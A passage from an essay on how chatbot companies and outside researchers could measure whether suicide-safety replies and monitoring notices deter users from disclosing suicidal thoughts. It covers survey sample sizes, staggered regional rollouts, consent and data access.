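| Still have suicidal thoughts | 50% | 43.75% | 50% |
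| Tell the chatbot again | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| Have the thoughts but don't tell the chatbot | 10% | 8.75% | 15% |

The logs would contain only the middle row. The bottom row shows which explanation is right, and a company can estimate it only by asking people. It would be even better to ask whether they had suicidal thoughts and told nobody, since someone who stopped using the chatbot may now talk to a sister or another chatbot. The share who had suicidal thoughts and told nobody should be calculated out of everyone assigned to a reply, not just those who still have such thoughts, because the reply may have changed who still has them.

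Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 completed surveys per group, or about 1,650 people at Koko's response rate. People put off by the reply may also be the least likely to answer a survey from the company that sent it. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how many visitors to Quebec's suicide prevention website dropped out when it asked for personal information. A university could run the survey without collecting names and pay people for answering. Some people would still hide suicidal thoughts, but this would distort the comparison less if it were equally common in both groups.

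The logs also may not show whether a person left the conversation because they felt calmer or because they gave up. Of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed, 16% went to sleep after talking to an AI system in a crisis. The researchers see this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, although one of those people went to sleep frustrated.

The classifier may also miss people who have switched from disclosing to hinting, so reviewers should read a random sample of later conversations, including unflagged ones, without knowing which reply each person received.

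### People who never write

A trial among flagged users can't measure the effect on people who have heard about monitoring and decided never to mention suicide. To look for this effect, a company could introduce a new notice or alert in some regions before others, choosing the order at random, and count disclosures among all users.

Suppose disclosures fall from 150 to 135 per 100,000 weekly users in the regions with the notice, and from 150 to 147 elsewhere. The notice would account for a fall of 12, or 8%. If the new safeguard also raised the classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 90%, the 8% loss would be below the break-even point of 11.1%. The company would need to include many regions in the test, because a local news story about a suicide could easily change the numbers in one or two.

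A test that staggers the rollout by region would have to count disclosures everywhere with an unchanged copy of the old classifier. Otherwise a more sensitive classifier would find more disclosures and could hide a real fall in how many people wrote. Even then, the test would miss the effect of a story that people in every region hear at once, such as a report that a chatbot called the police. Researchers could also survey the general public, including people who don't use chatbots, about whether they have ever held something back and what they expected to happen if they said it.

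### Withholding a safeguard

A trial can compare replies that all meet the clinicians' minimum, since nobody yet knows which of them is best. This largely avoids the usual objection to such trials, that some suicidal people would get worse protection so that a company could learn something. Hiding the crisis number from half of users to find out whether it deters them would be much harder to justify, but a company could vary where the number appears and what surrounds it. An independent board with the power to stop the trial should check the results as they come in, and if one reply is clearly better, everyone should get it.

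Consent is more difficult. Koko's users had accepted terms that let the company share their posts for research, but nobody asked them about this trial. Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much users should know about such experiments. An ethics committee waived consent for the Australian adverts because researchers couldn't get it before people searched. A chatbot company has less excuse, since it can ask when people create an account. However, people who worry about monitoring would be more likely to decline, and they are the most important people to study.

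Asking for consent during a crisis would be worse, since a frightened person would have to complete a form before getting a reply. One compromise is to tell all users that the company compares approved replies, let them opt out at any time, and ask for separate consent before sending a survey or letting outsiders read their conversations. The company should publish the plan beforehand, because first learning of the trial from a headline about secret experiments on suicidal users could deter people from disclosing.

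### What outside researchers would need

Small developers could run much of this testing themselves. A company that builds an app on another company's model holds its own logs and can usually change how replies are worded by editing its instructions to the model. Kireyev puts the cost of labelling refusals at about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations, so the main expense would be clinicians and follow-up.

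Independent researchers studying a large chatbot would need the company to tell them which reply each person was assigned, what the person saw, when each flag occurred, and which versions of the model and classifier were running. The company would also need to provide a code that links each person's conversations without identifying them. One of the two datasets Kireyev used has no user codes or dates, so researchers could not use it to find out whether a person came back a month later and tried again.

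If a filter blocks a message and the system doesn't save it, the data may leave out the person most affected by the safeguard. Researchers should therefore get a record of every block and error, with enough of the text to judge whether the message was a disclosure. Even a few sentences about a suicide attempt can identify someone, so researchers should read the text on a secure system run by the company or a trusted third party, and take away only labels and totals.
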